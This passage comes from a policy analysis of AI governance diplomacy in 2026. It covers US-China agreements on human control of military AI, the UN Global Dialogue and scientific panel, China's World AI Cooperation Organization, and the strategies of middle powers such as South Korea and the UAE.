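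Even so, it was a change for Trump. He told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". That is closer to a safety argument than anything Vance said in Paris. By then, growing technology outages in the United States had put Trump under pressure, and he had replaced his cyber director because of them.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

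The reported Chinese account is more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence doesn't mention military operations. Xi had already said in Washington in September that he wanted AI to be "always under human control", so his words don't necessarily mean that he accepted anything new in Shenzhen. He may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but so far the only evidence for the military rule is one American official's account.

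The rule would also need definitions. A drone strike on a single vehicle might not count as a "major" operation. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets that software drew up is involved in the decision, but perhaps not in any useful way. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower and much clearer about what it ruled out.

### The G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. In the summer of 2026, sources were already calling the summit a backdrop for their meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). The meeting could be the first chance to see whether the guardrails have any substance.

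The official programme leaves little room for them. Excélsior's *Sheinbaum confirma viaje a Miami para el G20* gives the central theme as growth through deregulation, abundant energy and innovation. Digi24's *SUA simplifică agenda summitului G20 și nu îi invită pe șefii FMI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has cut back the agenda and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who normally attend. The hosts expect delegations from 34 countries. Most of these delegations will learn from the press what the two leaders said about AI, even though they will be in Miami during the discussion.

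### Whether allies can restrain a rival outside the group

A weakness of a coalition of allies is that none of its members has authority over the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek. If these companies skip a test that American and British developers carry out, the coalition can object but cannot require them to run it.

Supporters of Pax Silica can reply that the coalition doesn't need China's consent, because its members control much of what Chinese developers need. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again on 16 November, the day after the San Francisco signing. Bessent also argues that keeping the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, a rival that falls far enough behind poses little threat, whatever precautions it takes.

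Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model gives this reply some support, because a larger lead makes the leading team more careful when capabilities are public. But the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, and a hostile coalition could also increase enmity. If the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the coalition widens the lead to 0.5 but doubles enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%.

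Beijing appears to see the coalition as hostile. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the sector, according to VOA's paraphrase. Xi still met Trump three days later, so the damage to relations was limited.

Another reply is that a small group can grow. Pax Silica went from seven members to 24 in about six months. China seems unlikely to join Pax Silica, which was built to compete with it, but the network of institutes could more plausibly include it. The network's members could offer a place to any country that lets others test its models and publishes its methods. China might refuse, as it stayed out of the testing agreement at Bletchley. The offer would at least make membership depend on conduct, including for American allies.

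### Who is left out of a deal between two powers

A deal between Washington and Beijing has the opposite weakness. It would cover the main rivals but leave out everyone else, including the developers in France, Canada, South Korea and the UAE that signed at Seoul. Those companies share the remaining 10% or so of computing power with the rest of the world. None of them leads the field now, but open-weight models let others catch up cheaply, and a company could move to a country outside the deal.

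This gap is smaller than it looks. The Chinese government can regulate Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models and never signed the Seoul commitments. A deal that covered those three companies would do more for safety than thirty more signatures from countries with no frontier developer. The two governments could also require foreign companies to meet the same standard before selling in either market, and few developers could ignore that requirement.

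Rivalry between the two governments is a greater obstacle to the deal than outsiders are. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump had said earlier in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". The three meetings have produced modest steps, which is the most that analysts expected.

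Unofficial talks may help with the next steps. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of dialogues between American and Chinese experts at universities and think tanks. Camp and Bachman wanted more technical specialists in such talks, because diplomats can't easily judge which promises about a model are verifiable.

None of this gives a say to countries that build no frontier models. If an American AI agent shut down a hospital in Nairobi, the incident channel would not require anyone to notify Kenya. Two powers negotiating alone will naturally define an incident as something that threatens one of them. They might also agree to tolerate risks that fall mainly on other people.

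Supporters of a bilateral start can point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated it among themselves, then opened it to all countries, and more than a hundred joined. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout for people everywhere, including those whose governments had no part in the talks. But France and China, which were building their own nuclear weapons, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

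## The case for giving every country a seat

The countries that joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty later had no part in its wording. Many UN officials, campaigners and governments want AI rules to start the other way round, with every country at the table while the text is still open. They give three reasons, which their speeches often run together:

- People who bear a risk should have a say in it.
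- People who live with other languages and conditions see harms that developers miss.
- Governments are less likely to follow rules that they had no part in making.

The claim about risk is a matter of fairness, while the claims about harms and compliance are predictions that could be wrong.

### A say for those who bear the risk

UN secretary-general António Guterres made the fairness argument in Geneva in July 2026. He said that someone was running an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

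This argument doesn't establish how much say each country should get. The Federal Reserve's interest rates affect borrowers in Kenya, but few people would give Kenya a vote on them. Consent seems to matter more when the harm could be severe and permanent, and when the people at risk get little in return. An engineered pathogen fits that description better than a biased hiring tool. If that's right, the Bletchley summit needed especially broad participation because it covered the dangers in which every country has the largest stake, but its hosts invited only a few dozen governments.

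Giving a government a seat is also not quite the same as giving its people a say, because a government that doesn't answer to its citizens can speak about their interests but can hardly consent for them.

### Harms that developers miss

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of appointed experts, noted in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that the main international initiatives rarely discussed some regions' priorities, such as access to computing power, control over training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. The body had also surveyed people about AI risks, and respondents from the UN's Western group saw those risks differently from other respondents.

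This argument from knowledge supports inviting whoever has that knowledge, who may not be a diplomat. A nurse who sees a chatbot give the wrong dose in Hausa knows something that neither OpenAI nor Nigeria's foreign ministry does. A ministry may also prefer to keep quiet about some harms, such as surveillance by its country's police. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, that civil society groups on the ground are the quickest to hear from people AI has hurt.

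Developers could get some of this knowledge without a summit by paying for tests in more languages, as the New Delhi signatories promised to do. But the developers would then choose which languages and harms to look at.

### Rules that countries had no part in making

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI argued that rules have to be global to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. It expected that red lines could be enforced only with worldwide support and monitoring. A ban on dangerous open-weight models in thirty countries, for example, would do little if a developer in a thirty-first could still publish one. A government that helped write the ban has less reason to shelter that developer or to dismiss the ban as foreign interference.

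The strength of this case depends on who can build the model in question. As the body pointed out, any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems get more expensive. Most governments lack the means to break a rule about the next frontier model, so the consent of a few is enough for now. Many more people can afford a capability that was at the frontier three years ago, so the case for universal rules grows stronger as a capability ages. The body accepted that selective membership was understandable at an early stage.

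It is harder to show that a seat alone makes a government more willing to comply. China had a seat at Bletchley and Seoul but did not endorse the texts on outside testing at either summit.

### Counting the countries left out

The advisory body also counted how many countries were missing. It took seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the UN's 193 member states had joined each one:

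- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial text (2024)

A country counted only if it took part in its own name, so membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough. By this rule, 118 countries had joined none of the seven, and they are very unevenly distributed.

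| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

Some of the results depend on which initiatives were counted. The only countries that had joined all seven were the G7 members, and no other country could have done so because the list includes a G7 statement. Dropping that statement would not change the figure of 118, though, since every G7 country had also joined the other six. The body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which is reasonable in a count of who gets invited when the UN is not the host.

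According to slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, nine of the 118 countries are among the top 60 AI nations. The other 109 have little AI industry by that measure. The objection to their absence is therefore stronger on fairness than on compliance, at least for rules about frontier models.

The count stopped at Seoul. The New Delhi declaration would shorten the list, but more than 100 UN members had not signed that either.

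### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN's answer to these gaps is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that is open to all member states but has no power to make rules. The General Assembly set it up by consensus on 26 August 2025, with resolution 79/325. Its purpose, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to exchange good practice, foster common approaches and help AI governance reflect every country's priorities.

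Six months of consultations came first, with regional, thematic and online meetings and more than 1,500 written submissions. In its launch announcement, carried by the news site IT-Online, the UN promised every government "an equal seat" and said developing countries would not attend as observers.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and delegations from 163 countries did. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives a higher figure of 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. On either count, more than twenty governments did not attend, perhaps because they lacked money or staff, or expected little from the meeting.

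The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary afterwards. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
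- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout a system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

None of the four mentions thresholds, testing before release or loss of control, the subjects that started the summit series.

The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva AI Summit. The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair it.

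### The scientific panel

The General Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives the Dialogue something to discuss besides national positions. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. They do not represent governments or employers. Yoshua Bengio, who already led the scientific report that began at Bletchley, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

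In its preliminary report, published a week before the Dialogue, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. It estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. It also said that governments need evidence before they act but may not get it until it is too late to act.

According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That leaves the hardest choices to governments, but it probably makes the findings easier for 193 of them to accept. The argument about missed harms also supports a panel like this more than a plenary, because forty specialists can debate what a model does in Bengali without first agreeing on a communiqué.

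Some participants in a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the panel had already extended the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building to safety and security. They also saw growing agreement on risks such as biological misuse and cyberattacks between the panel's report and Bengio's earlier one.

### Capacity first or safety first

Governments were the only group in the UN's consultations whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning building the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. This seems to weaken the argument that including more countries will produce stronger safety rules.

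The split looks less stark given how the question was asked. The form asked respondents to pick at most four themes as priorities for urgent action, as the submission by OECD (2026) shows, so a government could pick both safety and capacity-building. If the UN ranked the themes by how many respondents picked them, capacity-building could have come first even if nearly every government had also picked safety. The ranking therefore does not show that governments would give up one to get the other.

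AI safety is a concern in poorer countries too. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a civil society submission, called agreed definitions of "AI red lines" a critical outcome for the first session. Its red lines cover threats to human rights and democracy, so they are broader than those Chinese and Western scientists drew up in Beijing.

Still, a host who wants every government to sign a safety text should expect to offer training, equipment or money in return. A summit that discussed only thresholds for frontier models would offer most delegations nothing they had asked for. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of the statements in Geneva reached a similar view, finding that access to technology was the recurring theme that seemed able to produce commitments. It also found very little in those statements about where governments might deal with risks to peace and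 security.

Some spending, such as funding a laboratory in Kigali to test models, would count as both capacity-building and safety work. Without trained testers, a health ministry cannot find out whether a chatbot gives safe advice in its country's languages, and a government cannot judge whether a developer's safety framework is any good.

The two aims conflict over open-weight models. These models appeal to many developing countries because they are often cheaper than closed American ones, the news agency AP reported from Shanghai. The Dialogue's agenda also includes the development of open models. A safety rule that kept the most dangerous models closed would deny these governments something they value, so it would probably have to come with another way for them to get access.

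### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's own offer centres on access. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. The proposal did not win formal approval that year.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that is meant to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle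 East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that they also include 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The Asian founders include Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Laos and Pakistan.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more governments signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* in the Italian newspaper La Verità.

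No G7 or EU country was among the 29, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* pointed out. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the United States to join.

The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping said at the Shanghai conference that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and give 30 countries access to a Chinese weather tool that supports early warnings. He said China would also expand cooperation with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

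The weather tool could save lives, but the training offer is small. If a hundred countries shared the 5,000 places equally over five years, each could train ten people a year. The promises come from China rather than WAICO, so Beijing can extend or withdraw them without asking the other members.

### Service to developing countries or a bid for influence

Chinese officials present WAICO as a service to developing countries. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called it a response to the Global South's wish to close the digital divide. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in October that global governance could not become fairer unless developing countries built capacity and had a stronger voice (Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*).

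Observers outside China tend to see WAICO as part of a contest with Washington. George Chen of The Asia Group told AP that it could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. The opinion piece in The Business Times warned the West against dismissing WAICO as theatre, arguing that even without formal authority it can shape how countries use AI.

The same training course can help a country and extend China's influence. An engineer from Laos who spends a month learning on Chinese models comes home with a real skill and will probably keep using Chinese models. The US government has been just as open about wanting to spread its own standards, so China's wish for influence is no reason to treat WAICO as a sham.

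A better test is whether the members can ever make WAICO do something that China opposes. The early signs favour China. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and Guo said China would run its operations for now, though on the principle of joint consultation.

Some members have not chosen a side. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO three weeks after joining Pax Silica, and Brazil and Indonesia both signed the Bletchley and Paris texts. A government with no frontier AI developer can reasonably take training from one power and chips from another.

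Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at the first WAICO meeting, in Beijing, Iran's representatives proposed a department on AI ethics and asked for affordable access to computing power for every country. They also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack that they said killed 168 students at an Iranian school. Iran had signed none of the summit texts through Paris, so its seat at WAICO let it raise views that the summits had not included. The accusation also suggests why Washington is unlikely to accept the ambassador's invitation.

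WAICO's main value for safety would be its influence over Chinese developers. China wants to keep WAICO's members as customers, so it would have a reason to listen if they asked for better safeguards on the models they download from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

### Visas, notice and money

An invitation is of little use to someone who can't attend. Short notice, visa waits and travel costs made it harder for researchers from poorer countries to get to Bletchley. Hall and Ray point out in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that many of the European and American research institutions that did come had funding from large technology companies. Those companies also had a strong presence at the summit. So much of the independent expertise there came from the same few countries as the industry, and some of it was funded by the same companies.

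Hall and Ray thought the guest list and the agenda made each other worse. They attributed part of the shift towards catastrophic risk after ChatGPT to American technology companies, and suspected that 27 countries could agree more easily on distant dangers than on misinformation or copyright. Participants who join after the host has set the agenda can discuss it but can't do much to change it.

These barriers are among the easier problems to fix. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for a "practical, transparent, and predictable" process, and predictability requires almost nothing from a host. The month and city of the next Dialogue were public by August 2026, about nine months ahead. That gives a researcher in Dhaka time to apply for a visa and look for a grant, although the United States could still refuse her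 entry.

India went furthest by opening its summit to the public, but visitors don't take part when officials agree on the text.

### The AI for Good commission

A seat at a large meeting can also matter less than membership of a smaller body beside it. On 2 July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched the AI for Good Global Commission, with about 44 members. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, presented it. Its members include national leaders from Estonia, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, UN officials, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

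Civil society and academics have no seats. Livingstone and others signed an open letter to Bogdan-Martin objecting that states and companies alone could not shape AI governance. Giulio Coppi of the campaign group Access Now complained that the accompanying summit had spent a week hearing "what the industry say 'good' means". His organisation planned a rival event called Not AI for Good.

The argument about missed harms supports the critics, since the commission left out the people most likely to notice them. But the commission also gives Togo's leader regular access to the head of the company that makes most of the world's AI chips, in a group small enough for a conversation. The summits have rarely offered that kind of access. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is a member, so the two largest powers cannot dominate the commission directly.

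It is meant to widen access, build trust and narrow digital divides, starting with the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, but it can't make rules. The ITU modelled it on a 2010 broadband commission. Stokel-Walker notes that after 15 years of that commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's population was still offline.

Real influence may lie in less prominent meetings on technical standards. During the same week in Geneva, engineers worked on standards for testing models and verifying the identity of AI agents. Chinese institutions led much of this work, including a push for shared evaluation methods by CAICT, the think tank behind the Chinese industry commitments. Standards determine what counts as a safe model in practice, and a country can influence them only if it has engineers with time to attend the meetings. Governments that asked for capacity first may have understood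 this better than the groups that asked for safety.

### Agreement among 193 states

A country that attends every meeting still has to persuade the others. A moderator in Geneva asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer the Global South more than a performative seat. She replied that finding agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible".

Governments reduce the number of negotiating parties by forming blocs, but a bloc's position can leave out views held by some of its members. According to EJIL: Talk!, the statement from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Uruguay, a member, issued its own statement calling for AI grounded in human rights law.

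Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global rules were out of reach in the present political climate. He said the world would instead get "national frameworks applied globally", along with company policies that users everywhere have to accept. This is a good reason to expect little from the Dialogue, but it also strengthens the complaint about fairness. Without global rules, people in Togo will live under rules from Washington, Beijing and Brussels and the terms of service of a few companies.

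Supporters of the UN can answer that some useful cooperation doesn't need a treaty. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus, so 193 states can agree on an institution, even if they can't agree on what developers must do. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had proposed that governments use such a meeting to voluntarily report AI incidents that their own agencies couldn't handle. That would give Kenya a place to report such incidents, which it lacks under the channel between Washington and Beijing.

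Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found it too abstract. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue, but so far the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. Unless the General Assembly extends that mandate, the Dialogue, which gave every country a seat, will end in May 2027.

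## What South Korea, the UAE and other middle powers want from taking part

A government that doubts 193 states can agree and has no seat in talks between the US and China can still act with countries of similar size. Writers on AI policy call such countries middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or rules give it some leverage over how companies deploy their models there. South Korea and the UAE roughly fit this definition. Both have companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but none of those companies leads the field.

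### The middle-power argument

Advocates want middle powers to use summits to gain access to the best models and chips, influence the rules, and have a voice on safety.

Access to AI models became urgent for middle powers in June 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. A Toronto hospital that had built its records system on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight. At the G7 summit that month, France worried that the US would deny such models to allies that needed them to protect energy, water and health networks. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the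 compromise, under which "trusted partners" would get access when others did not.

The usual remedy is to pool resources. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, popularised the idea of middle powers working together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. *Capability club*, from the European think tank ECFR, applies the idea to AI and proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share the cost of developing frontier models. Brookings makes a more modest proposal, that middle powers concentrate on AI for power grids, ports, hospitals and other places where customers care who controls the system. Even that would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that the most likely European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

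Middle powers might gain influence over the rules if both the United States and China trust them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which compares South Korea, Singapore and India, argues that capable third countries can mediate and certify when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims. For example, a laboratory in Singapore could test an American and a Chinese model by the same method, and each government might trust the laboratory's results more than the other government's. Neither government is publicly known to have offered unreleased models for such a test.

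*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the strongest recent text on safety, and it asks for more than any summit declaration has. Norway and Finland led it, and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it on 21 September, along with the president of the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and for shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

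Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *What AI Summits Are For* that America and China will govern the technology itself for the foreseeable future, whatever others say. He thinks middle powers should instead use summits to find out what is coming and to make deals. He and Sam Winter-Levy describe three routes to frontier AI: "bandwagoning" with a great power, playing both sides, and a "sovereignty moonshot", an expensive attempt to build it at home. The UAE has mostly taken the first route, while South Korea is trying the third without giving up the first.

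### South Korea

South Korea's leaders linked AI safety to sales from the start. At a forum beside the 2024 summit, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo called safety "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. At the forum, fourteen companies, six of them Korean, announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a voluntary promise to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits. A company like Samsung, which sells phones and chips worldwide, gains some trust from such a promise while giving up very little.

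South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, and its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires developers of models above a set level of computing power to assess and reduce the models' risks. Officials have promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year, but the duty is legally binding, unlike the summit texts.

South Korea also wants its own models. Its national foundation model project, launched in June 2025, aims to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. It began with five competing teams. According to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*, the government dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud in January 2026, the latter because it had adapted foreign models instead of training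 its own from scratch. The start-up Motif Technologies joined later but lost its place in August, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

This spending stems from much the same worry about access that the G7 has. Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said in August that export controls on AI were becoming a reality and that South Korea needed strong models of its own for national security and economic sovereignty (OhmyNews, *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*).

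By October the government had decided that the contest was not enough. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a second programme, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, meant to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Of that money, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and the rest would buy training data. Participating companies must match the public money. The programme is due to start in March 2027, a month after the government expects to choose two finalists in the contest.

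Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of South Korea's whole public budget for the programme in less than two days. The leading models that South Korea is trying to match also keep improving. "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

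South Korea could contribute more to a safety agreement through hardware than through AI models. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, and Korean companies lead in making it. If governments wanted to allow sales of advanced processors only to developers that test their models, they would want South Korea's cooperation.

South Korea's developers would add less than the list of signatories suggests. Naver and Samsung signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but they are not among the companies left in the government's contest. Of those that remain, LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed only the looser business pledge, and Upstage signed neither document.

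### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE's two signatories, TII and G42, are both close to the state. TII publishes the Falcon family of open-weight models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls G42.

G42 once had close ties to China, but the Russian trade site ServerNews reports that it cut them before its deal with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments a month later. Signing may have helped show American partners and officials that the company was reliable, although the timing is the only evidence for that.

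American chips came more slowly. In November 2025 the United States let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. On 10 July 2026 it began treating the UAE like South Korea, India and European countries for many sensitive goods, having previously grouped the UAE with China and Yemen. G42, its cloud division Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE can now buy AI chips without a licence.

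This access may not last, because G42's and Core42's status expires in April 2027 unless they become US companies or the Commerce Department renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that American export-control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how a company could meet it. Incorporating in Delaware might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake, which it has reportedly discussed. The UAE may therefore have sold control of its best-known AI company by the time it hosts the 2028 summit.

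There is little sign that promises about safety won the UAE its chips. The Commerce Department's reasons, as reported by Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, were help against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Critics suspect that a deal involving the Trump family also played a part. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company the family started. The White House denies any conflict of interest. At most, the Seoul signature removed one objection to a decision that Washington made for other reasons.

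Status better explains the UAE's interest in summits. Hosting in 2028 would put the Gulf at the centre of a series that began in Britain, and Pax Silica already gives the UAE a place among Washington's partners. The UAE also has a practical stake in safety. WAM (2026), the state news agency, reports a plan to use AI agents in half of government operations within two years. An agent that deletes the wrong files would be a national problem if many ministries used it.

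The UAE government's position on rules is less settled. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told the UN Dialogue in July 2026 that governments should focus on AI's impact and outcomes instead of regulating the technology, and focus less on individual models. Two months later the foreign minister signed the call for mandatory testing before release, which means examining individual models. The UAE will have to choose between these approaches or combine them when it sets the agenda for 2028.

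The UAE's main contribution to a safety agreement would be data centres and the money to build them. A country that hosts a large data centre can set conditions for using it, such as requiring proof that a developer has tested its model. But Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies planning data centres in the UAE, and the US government could cut off the supply of chips to those centres. In practice, the UAE would probably need US consent to turn away an American developer.

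### India's use of its own summit

India used the summit it hosted mainly to attract business and claim a larger role. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes how the Indian government promoted the idea that middle powers could reshape AI. Perrigo thought the event was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India as a diplomatic meeting. Many AI companies announced deals with Indian companies that week, and their chief executives praised the country's workforce and its publicly run digital services. Kratsios offered visiting governments American-built AI infrastructure, telling them "They build it; it's yours." India gained investment and attention, and the companies' promises on languages benefited Indian users. India asked for less on severe risks than South Korea had as co-host in 2024.

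### Whether middle powers can act together

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis points out in GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* that middle powers disagree with one another like any other countries. The lists of signatories from late 2026 support this. In the table, "no" in the first column means only that a country had not signed when the call was published, since the call remains open to others.

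| Country | September call for control of frontier models | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Singapore, UAE | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | No |
| Germany, Netherlands | Yes | Expected to sign later |
| India, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| France | No | No |

Several countries that would matter most to a coalition on safety are missing from the September call. South Korea's absence is odd, because President Lee Jae Myung praised multilateral cooperation at the UN that same week. Britain was absent too, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that his country would help to lead a global agreement on AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) nevertheless describes the call as a promising sign that middle powers are building the networks they need. Britain will have another opportunity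 when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, another think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers succeed more often when they choose a narrow issue and avoid confronting the great powers. Sharing reports of AI incidents might be such an issue. If an AI agent broke into a bank in Seoul, officials in Ottawa and Canberra would want to know how it got in, and South Korea would lose little by telling them. Building a joint frontier model would be much harder, because the partners would have to agree on who pays, where the computers go and whose companies profit, which EU members still argue about among themselves.

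### How much room dependence leaves them

Even the plans for independence rely on American hardware. South Korea's frontier programme would start with 10,000 Nvidia processors, and Noetra, a comparable Japanese project, plans to use about 27,500. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

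In return, the United States may ask its partners to stay out of competing groups. A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August and cited by Brookings, says that Pax Silica members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". This was clearly aimed at China's WAICO, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

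Some advocates think middle powers could get better terms by threatening to switch suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that a bloc could turn to open-weight models or European chip designs if the United States restricted access. The threat is more believable for models than for chips, because a ministry can download a Chinese model within a day, while replacing thousands of Nvidia processors would take years.

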